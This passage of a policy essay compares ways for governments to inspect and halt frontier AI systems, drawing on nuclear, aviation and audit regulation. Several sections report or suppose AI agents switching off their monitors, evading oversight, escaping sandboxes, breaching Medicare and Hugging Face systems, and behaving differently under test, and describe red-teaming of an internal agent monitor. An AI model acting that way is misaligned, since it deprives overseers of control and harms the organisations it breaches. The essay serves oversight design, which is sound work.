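METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which removes one of the conflicts that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat. But Anthropic still chose the evaluator, and the few people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate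 them tend to know one another socially. Evidence on inspectors elsewhere suggests that some closeness is tolerable if somebody else repeats part of the work. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR, so none of them is well placed to do that.

METR's two and a half people, working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks, would have spent about 1,100 hours on one question about Anthropic. That is nearly as long as the 1,245 hours a year that the NRC staff proposed to spend on a whole nuclear site after the cuts of 2026. The comparison makes METR's effort look more adequate than it was, because a reactor hardly changes from one year to the next and the NRC has decades of rules about what to look for, whereas a frontier developer trains several models a year using methods that it keeps changing. Still, METR's hours were not absurdly few for a first attempt, and the team now has six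 people.

Gyges makes its strongest case on authority. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. An NRC resident inspector cannot shut down a reactor either, but agency officials can do so on the inspector's evidence, and the reactor's owner cannot remove the inspector. If METR found something alarming at Anthropic, it could tell the company and publish what the redactions allowed. Its influence would depend on embarrassment to the company, Anthropic's own safety policy, and whether a government noticed.

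Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was premature to talk of evaluators "verifying" safety, because developers' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach but wrote in a personal capacity. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and good scores on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them.

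A resident inspector who finds a broken pump at a nuclear plant can point to a licence that lists the pump and limits how many days the plant may run without it. An evaluator who finds an AI model disabling its monitor has no such document, so any case for a halt begins with an argument about how much the finding matters. The NRC's staff had this kind of argument over the Davis-Besse plant in 2001, though they had a figure for acceptable risk to argue about.

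Cotra's remedy is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Scientists outside the industry could then form their own views, rival developers could learn from one another's precautions, and the public could tell good evaluators from those that are merely friendly to developers. Shared technical standards might eventually follow. By that standard, METR's November assessment is disappointing, though METR is not at fault. The redactions were meant to keep competitors from learning how to speed up, but the redacted paragraphs would also have let outsiders check the conclusion.

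Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluation results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. She added that evaluators can miss a great deal if they test a model without its harness, the surrounding software that lets it carry out tasks, because a weak model in a good harness can outperform a stronger one. Anthropic has said it will propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their access and independence.

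### The American testers lose their public voice

The US government has its own technical staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that became the main federal tester of AI models. President Biden's administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it voluntarily since then. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cited a report that Chris Fall would become CAISI's director.

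In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while officials carried out the president's new executive order. CAISI could still evaluate models and share results inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story from the Wall Street Journal, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. OpenAI had called the week before for the government to strengthen CAISI.

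The Journal's story appeared on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. When the Commerce Department acted against the model three days later, its own testers had instructions not to publish, so their silence is little evidence of whether they had found anything.

The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, although the centre formally remains an independent division of the Commerce Department.

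There is a reasonable argument for giving the government's testers a shorter line to the White House. In June, any conclusion the government's specialists reached may never have made it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. That failure is less likely if testers can call the decision-makers. In 2011, Japan's prime minister would have been better served by a specialist who could answer his questions.

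At CAISI, the line between technical advice and politics is informal, and results are no longer routinely published. Japan's 2012 law draws that line explicitly by letting the prime minister give instructions in a nuclear emergency, except on purely technical judgments. CAISI's staff have no comparable protection. If a White House official asked them to soften a finding about a favoured company, or sharpen one about a company in disgrace, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with. Routine publication would guard against this better than reorganisation, and the administration could resume it without new legislation.

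### Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a better public record. Its own researchers attacked Fable 5's safeguards before release and have published their methods for breaking other safeguards. Its results can embarrass a developer, and they give British ministers technical advice that does not come from a company.

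But AISI has no statutory power. It cannot demand a model, enter a developer's office or stop a release, and nearly all the models it most wants to test belong to American companies that share them by agreement. The United States has asked developers to let it test models first. If they comply, AISI will have less time with each model before its public release, and in the worst case it will receive a model only after the US government has decided what to do about it. In June, allied governments learned that Washington could remove a model they were using without warning them.

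If the two institutes tested the same model separately and then compared results, each would have the kind of repeat check that made the Gujarat auditors report honestly. Both would need access to the model at about the same time and the freedom to disagree.

### Three months to hear about Medicare

Testing a model before release does not help a government find out what the model does afterward. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

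An intrusion by an AI agent can look like any other unusual traffic, even to the Australian government, which owned the portal. The records that would explain it, such as what the agent was asked to do and what it did next, belong to the developer. During those three months Australia could not have ordered anyone to stop the agent, because it did not know about the intrusion. News of a serious breach would have reached Canberra just as slowly if the same people had made the same decisions about whom to tell.

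Nuclear plants must report significant events to the NRC at once, a rule the agency adopted after Three Mile Island. The rules for AI are newer and have gaps. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives them five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports go to European authorities. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires reports to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but only for critical safety incidents, and a breach with minor effects would probably not count as one.

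An embedded evaluator might have spotted the Medicare breach sooner. OpenAI already shares information about internal incidents with METR. But METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI could have legally prevented it from publishing conclusions that relied on private information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluator who learns of an attack on a government's computers needs clear permission, and preferably a duty, to tell that government.

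### Who can lawfully inspect, and who can halt?

Only the European Union has a law designed to let one authority both examine a general-purpose AI model and take it off the market. The American government has shown that it can halt a model by other means. Most other measures either rely on consent or are not yet law.

| Regime | Status | Who may inspect | Who may halt | On what evidence | Appeal |
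|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, or experts it appoints | Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines for refusal | Whatever makes the step "necessary and appropriate" | EU courts |
| US export controls | Law, but its use on AI models is disputed | Commerce Department can demand records | Commerce Department, by requiring a licence | None that it has to publish | To the department's own under secretary; court review is limited |
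| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, but voluntary for developers | Federal testers, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| California frontier AI law | Law | Nobody; developers report incidents | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines | Breach of the law's duties | State courts |
| Illinois audit law | Law | Auditors | Nobody through the audit itself | Not applicable | Not applicable |
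| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Proposed, as is the clause on AI | Cyber security regulators | A minister, by directing regulated firms | A threat to national security | Judicial review |
| California recommendations of November 2026 | Proposed | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | No legal test yet | None yet |
| Assure Act, a bill of December 2026 | Proposed | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | No legal test yet | None yet |

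### Europe: a power that starts with a letter

Under Article 91, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over the documents the Act makes it keep, along with any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate what the Act calls a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market. It can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations and demand access to the model, including its source code.

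The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who cannot work for the developers. The panel can formally alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and the alert can prompt an evaluation. Neither the NRC nor the FAA has quite this arrangement, in which outside scientists have a legal right to alert the officials who can act.

Article 93 then lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. There is no such explicit test for a recall, which the Commission need only find necessary and appropriate. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,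 whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Developers can also be fined for giving misleading information or withholding access to a model.

A developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts, but they remain in effect during the challenge unless a judge suspends them. An American reactor owner who receives an immediately effective order is in much the same position.

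On paper, these powers meet more of the requirements for independent judgment than anything the United States has, because the Commission can get its own evidence and act on it. Their weaknesses are speed and scope. The three articles contain no emergency procedure. If the Commission suspected a serious jailbreak, it would have to draft a reasoned request, obtain access, and find people able to test the model before it had evidence of its own. It could skip the evaluation and ask for a recall, but it would then be in Lutnick's position, without evidence of its own, and would also have to defend its reasons in court. Article 93 provides for taking models off the market, but it does not mention stopping a training run or a company's use of a model on its own premises, where Apollo expects some of the worst dangers to arise.

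The powers are also new. The Act's duties have applied to newly released general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The United States: a halt without an inspection

The executive order of 2 June calls for a framework in which developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days. The order does not empower the government to require access, or to hold a model back if testers object to what they find. The Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

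The Commerce Department used export controls to stop Fable 5 without having inspected anything at Anthropic. The 2018 export control law lets the government demand books and records from the firms it covers, so the department could probably have first asked for Anthropic's records of how customers had been using the model.

A company that objects can appeal to the under secretary for industry and security, who runs the bureau that made the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who held that post in June, later defended the order before Congress. The 2018 law also exempts these decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so a company can only argue in court that the government violated the constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. Unlike the NRC, the officials behind the Fable order did not have to defend their evidence at a hearing, so they had less reason to collect any.

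### Britain and the American states

The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. It would bring large data centres under cyber security regulation and let a minister give directions to regulated firms when national security is at risk. A proposed clause would bring AI into the bill. This route has some appeal for Britain, which hosts few frontier developers but has some of the data centres where models run. But a direction to a British data centre would not affect a model running in Virginia, and shutting down a data centre would also stop everything else running there. AISI could supply the technical reasons for such a direction. A minister would be wise to have them, because the direction would depend on a threat to national security and a court would want to know what that threat was.

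American state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects employees who report dangers, and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No state official may enter a developer's offices to check whether the company follows its framework. The recommendations made in California in November have no legal force, and the Assure Act is only a bill.

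Illinois has an audit law, so in principle someone will examine AI developers from inside. Whether the audits find problems will depend largely on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone repeats part of the work to check it. Audits in Gujarat were compulsory too, and many of them reported polluting factories as clean.

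## Which of these designs could give authorities their own basis for halting AI systems?

The European Commission can legally take an AI model off the market but has no staff inside the companies that build them, while METR has people inside Anthropic but no power to stop anything. Nuclear and aviation regulators have combined legal power with inside access in several ways, some of which would suit AI better than they suit reactors. The closest fit is probably a resident team with a legal right of access, backed by government testers who run the models themselves. Even then, the authority would often be unsure why a model had misbehaved.

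### How overseeing a model differs from overseeing a reactor

An authority could run a second copy of an AI model, because a model is a file of numbers, whereas the NRC could not build a second Davis-Besse to see whether the vessel head would hold. Given a copy, government testers could set it the same task thousands of times on their own computers, changing one condition at a time. The engineering colleges in Gujarat did something similar when they remeasured the same chimneys, but each repeat required a site visit.

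A model is among the most valuable things a developer owns, and each extra place that stores a copy gives thieves another target. Michael Bennett, a researcher who favours state supervision of AI companies, suggests that testers do the most sensitive work at the developer's offices. A copy also comes without the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's abilities and risks depend increasingly on both.

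Models also change much faster than reactors. Ball wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers were already updating their models nearly every week. A safety finding about one version may therefore not hold for the next.

Much of the danger may come before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to arise during training, when a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to determine. They conclude that the law should cover large developers as organisations, including their internal activities, rather than particular models. This approach resembles the NRC's oversight of a plant more than the FAA's approval of a design.

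Unlike a pump, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Testers who see a model disable its monitor have strong evidence of a problem, but they learn much less from a test in which nothing goes wrong. Tests are therefore more useful for imposing a halt than for lifting one, and an authority that wants to lift a halt will also need records of how the model behaved in real use.

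### Resident teams

Outsiders have tried the equivalent of resident inspection at AI companies only on a small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The paper calls for resident evaluators to check whether monitors cover what internal agents do, whether the agents can get around the limits on them, and whether models behave as intended throughout development.

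A nuclear inspector can stand in the control room, but an AI developer's work runs on computers in many places and its staff make many decisions in chat channels, so a resident inspector there needs accounts and permissions more than a desk. Bennett doubts that AI supervisors need to be based on site permanently, and notes that British bank supervisors mostly are not. Charnock and colleagues prefer to have them on site, where they pick up more context and the developer can better protect sensitive material.

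An AI resident would also have no equivalent of a reactor's licence to cite. A law could create one by listing the monitors that must work whenever a developer's agents are running, and requiring the agents to stop if a monitor stays off for more than, say, an hour. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an American advocacy group, contains a version of this. Each developer would have to state in advance when it would stop developing or using a model. If the government and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they agreed. As with Japan's reactors, the company would have to justify starting again.

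### Live data feeds

The NRC's live feed works because engineers agree on which readings show that a reactor is in trouble. There is no agreed list for AI, but some readings are obvious candidates. A feed could show whether each monitor is running, what share of the agents' actions it covers, how many of its alarms staff have not yet reviewed, who has changed the agents' permissions, and how much data is leaving the network. Officials would not need to see customers' conversations.

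These readings would not reveal what a model was trying to do. A week without alarms could mean the agents had behaved well or had found a way past the monitor, and an official would need a resident or a tester to determine which.

Unlike the NRC's feed, an AI feed would have to run all the time, because a developer may not know that it has an emergency. It would need its own equipment, which the agents could not alter, so that an alarm would be raised if a monitor stopped transmitting. ARI proposes a much slower system, in which developers would report to the government each quarter on how much of their research AI was doing, and within four business days of a major change. Those reports would help officials follow a trend but would arrive too late for most emergencies.

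### In-house expertise protected by statute

Japan brought its specialists inside the regulator and barred the prime minister from instructing it on purely technical questions. Of these designs, this one benefits most from an authority's ability to copy a model. The United States already has government testers, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies that let it test their models.

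The tests still depend on the companies' consent. A statute could give testers a right to examine any model from a large developer, including copies saved during training and versions without safeguards. It could also require them to send their conclusions directly to the official with the power to halt the model, and forbid anyone to edit the conclusions on the way.

The Hamaoka case shows that protected experts are not enough on their own. Japan's regulator had the staff and legal independence to rerun Chubu's earthquake calculations but did not. A law for AI should therefore require testers to repeat some of each developer's own safety tests, chosen at random. This would take far fewer resources than modelling an earthquake fault, because the testers could run the developer's test on the same model.

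### Separate investigators

An AI accident board would have one large advantage over the NTSB, because investigators could rerun an event with small changes, which nobody can do with a crashed aircraft. This would work only if the developer had saved the logs and the exact version of the model, so the law would have to say how long developers must keep them, as aviation rules do for cockpit recordings.

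Investigators would also need much better access than they have had so far. In July and August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. With subpoena power like the NTSB's, they could have demanded the data but would still have needed more people to read it.

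An AI developer would replace its model several times during an investigation as long as the NTSB's. An AI board would therefore do most of its useful work through urgent recommendations, like the NTSB's after the Potomac collision. Because the board could not order a halt, it would be free to say that the regulator should have ordered one.

### Delegation with the power to take it back

Five developers that each updated a model every week would produce about 260 versions a year. No government team could examine each one thoroughly, so an authority would have to delegate part of the work. The FAA does this with Boeing's staff, and its experience with MCAS shows how an authority can lose track of a design it has formally approved.

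The FAA could take back certification of each new 737 MAX in 2019 because it still employed people who could do it. An AI authority that delegated everything would keep the legal right to resume the work but lose the ability. ARI would guard against this by having the government permanently carry out some examinations in every field of risk, even if private examiners took over most of the rest. Officials could then compare the private results with their own. The examiners' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and in the final phase the government would choose one of the two examiners for each field. Similar measures made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

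### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a developer's agents are working on research for its next model. At 2 a.m. they switch off the software that records and checks what they do. An engineer notices at 9 a.m. and tells the authority. The case is invented but plausible, since Charnock and colleagues cite recent incidents in which agents evaded oversight and escaped from the closed environments meant to contain them.

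The authority needs to know whether the agents are still running unwatched, what they did during the seven hours, and whether they would do it again. The table shows what the authority could learn under each design, with time counted from 9 a.m.

| Design | After an hour | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The company's account | A longer account from the company | Any documents the company agrees to send |
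| Resident team | Whether the agents have stopped and the monitor is back on | Which systems the agents reached, from the remaining records and from talking to staff | Whether the company's explanation fits the records |
| Live data feed | When the monitor went silent, and whether the agents are still using computing power | Whether an unusual amount of data left the network | Whether the monitor has stayed on since |
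| In-house experts with a copy of the model | Which questions to ask the company | A first estimate of how often the model does this in a replica of the company's system | Whether the company's repair works in tests |
| Separate investigators | That the incident happened | What the records contain, if the law lets investigators seize them | A first factual account and perhaps an urgent recommendation |
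| Delegation | What the company's designated staff report | Those staff members' analysis, and the results of a spot check | The authority's own findings, if it has taken the work back |

The live feed helps most at the start, because it would have raised an alarm at 2 a.m., seven hours before the engineer did. Those hours could matter a great deal, since a model of a trillion one-byte numbers takes up a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy out of the building in about 13 minutes.

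The testers become useful within a day. If the model switches off its monitor in 1% of runs, 300 runs would show the behaviour at least once about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At a rate of one in 10,000, 300 runs would probably miss it, but a company that gives its agents 10,000 tasks a day would still have about one case a day. Testers who find nothing can therefore conclude only that the behaviour is uncommon in their replica.

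None of these designs would reliably let regulators determine within a week why the agents did it. The agents might have misread an instruction, learned in training that monitoring slowed them down, or tried to hide something, and researchers could argue for months about which explanation is right.

The authority can order a short halt before that argument ends, because a short halt costs little and the threshold probability of harm that justifies it, *C*/(*L* + *C*), is therefore low. Suppose that pausing the agents costs the company $20 million a day in lost work (*C*), and that a stolen or uncontrolled model would do $2 billion of damage (*L*). The threshold is 20/2,020, or about 1%, for a one-day pause and 600/2,600, or about 23%, for a 30-day pause.

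Seven unexplained hours would justify the one-day pause but perhaps not the longer one. An official could order the one-day pause at 10 a.m. based on the feed and a call from the resident team, then use the records and the tests to decide whether to extend it. The order would apply to the company's internal agents but not its public products, whereas the June order effectively took Fable 5 away from everyone.

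This works only if an official who can sign the order is on duty, so an AI authority would need a written chain of command before the first emergency.

### How many people would it take?

Two inspectors at each of about 54 American nuclear plants add up to about 108 people. Bennett reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 in total. Placing teams the size of the Federal Reserve's at five frontier AI developers would take 75 to 100 people.

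The count of five is approximate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also puts the number at roughly five, and suggests that at this scale a government could assess developers faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at five to ten. Covering ten would take 150 to 200 people, still close to the size of the NRC's resident programme.

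These figures leave out the testers and specialists who would support the teams, as well as the staffing needed on nights and weekends, when AI agents keep working. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and about five once they take holidays. A team of 15 could do this and still have ten people for other work, but an NRC-style pair of inspectors could not, as Peach Bottom showed.

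An authority could afford to pay these people. Paying 100 experts $1 million a year each, far above normal government salaries, would cost $100 million a year, about seven times the budget of the Chemical Safety Board. Financial regulators usually recover such costs through fees on the firms they supervise, and an AI authority could charge frontier developers similar fees.

Recruiting the experts would be harder. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that AI companies can pay much more than governments and that this makes regulatory capture more likely. He hopes some experts will want to serve the public and take part in important decisions. A government that wanted 100 experts would have to recruit many of them from the developers or from evaluators such as METR, whose own teams are small. It would therefore need a rule like the FAA's to stop new staff from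 overseeing a recent employer.

### Civil servants, auditors or licensed private bodies?

Most people who want AI developers inspected from the inside disagree about who should do it. Wills wants civil servants to do it, as they do in banking. A law would forbid companies to do certain things, such as train very large models, unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and question staff. They would have wide discretion in how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a release or revoking a licence. Wills prefers this approach mainly because he thinks nobody can yet write good detailed rules for such a fast-changing technology, whereas officials can learn and adjust.

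Bennett agrees, and adds that companies learn to satisfy predictable checks without becoming safer. An official who can ask for anything is harder to prepare for. He also points out that close, continuous supervision is expensive, so governments reserve it for industries with few firms and severe accidents, such as nuclear power and the largest banks. Frontier AI meets both conditions for now.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a profession of private auditors, so that oversight would not rely entirely on governments having enough expertise, staff and speed. Customers, insurers and investors could also use the auditors' published conclusions. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Findings would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed, because a conclusion about an AI system can become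 misleading within days or weeks. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which already assess developers and could get more work under this plan.

The paper grades audits from level 1 to level 4, according to how much the auditor has to trust the company. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Only a level 4 audit could rule out serious deception by the company, and the paper says that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. This limits how far an audit can give a government an independent technical judgment, and government examiners using the same methods would face the same limit. But an authority can decide on a short halt without a level 4 audit, by answering a narrower question such as whether a monitor was off at 2 a.m.

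Ball, who also contributed to the auditing paper, would give the state a smaller role. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that passed a yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw that protection, and the commission could withdraw the body's licence.

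Ball fears that a single government regulator would be captured by AI companies, or by lawyers, doctors, teachers and media firms whose work AI threatens and who could lobby to slow AI down. He also expects Congress to underfund the regulator, as he says it has underfunded the Bureau of Industry and Security, which later issued the order against Fable 5. He thinks competing private bodies would use new technology sooner and cost developers less.

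Ball's plan is weak because developers would choose their own overseer, as the factories in Gujarat did. The plan also provides no way to order a halt. Withdrawing legal protection might make a developer more careful about its next release, but it would not stop agents that are already running.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September for a compromise in which private evaluators work inside the companies but the government makes every decision. He thinks the government lacks the talent to do the work itself. Departments are also competing to run AI policy, so a team built in one of them might be sidelined if another won. He also expects the companies' staff to stop talking freely if officials joined their chat channels. This last worry may be exaggerated, since nuclear plant workers do take concerns to the NRC's resident inspectors, though they have had decades to get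 used to them.

Leicht concedes that private evaluators could be captured and that the government would need some experts of its own to watch them. Ball's commission would also need such experts to decide which private bodies to license, as would the body that audits the auditors. Choosing between public and private examiners therefore affects how many government experts a country needs, but every version needs some to work well.

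*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares four ways of making developers protect their models from theft and misuse. The researchers rated government enforcement, with inspections and the power to suspend a company's operations, highest for security and likely compliance, but expected it to burden the industry most. The ratings are judgments based on interviews and seven existing regimes, so they do not measure how any AI regime has performed.

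For now the United States is relying on private auditors and AI companies' goodwill. On 3 December the White House published pledges by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies will hire the auditors themselves.

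Private evaluators can also be dismissed on political grounds. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. The criticism may be unfair to individual evaluators, but an official could use it as an excuse to ignore an alarming finding.

### Could a government abuse the power to halt?

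Londono (2026) raises a different objection in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that policymakers have been quick to restrain AI companies while the government's power to punish them has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. The June order against Fable 5 supports his argument, because the government published no technical reason for it and was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Even ARI, which wants stronger regulation, complained that the administration was regularly blocking releases on unspecified criteria.

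The concern about expression is strongest when an order takes a public model away from its users, and much weaker when it pauses agents that do a company's internal research. A law could therefore make it easier to halt internal work than to withdraw a public product. Another reason to do this is that an authority can often gather enough evidence to justify a narrow halt sooner than a broad one.

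Supporters of a halting power can reply that the government already has one. Leicht describes a system in which the White House tells developers what it wants and they comply because they fear what would happen if they refused. A statute could limit that power by saying who may use it, for what reasons and for how long. If Congress does nothing, companies will still face these demands, with no clear rule to cite in court.

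ARI's version of such a statute would let only named senior officials issue an emergency order, after advice from technical staff. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of ongoing or imminent severe harm. In the invented incident, a three-day pause would cost $60 million, so the threshold for ordering it would be about 3%. Early evidence could meet that threshold, and the authority would then have three days to find stronger evidence. It would struggle to do so without inspectors or testers, so the government has a reason to hire them in advance.

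These limits would not prevent every abuse. An official who wanted to hurt a company could halt its new model on launch day, when 72 hours would do the most damage, and might issue a second order the following week unless the law forbade it. A government could also spare a company it liked. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the head of a new AI regulator at will, for ordering a halt or refusing to order one.

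Congress could make both kinds of abuse easier to see by separating the technical finding from the order to halt. Experts with no power to halt anything would record their findings and how sure they were, and the law would require the authority to publish their conclusion with the order, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The experts would also have to publish any finding of serious danger that officials did not act on. A president could still overrule the experts, but would have to do so publicly.
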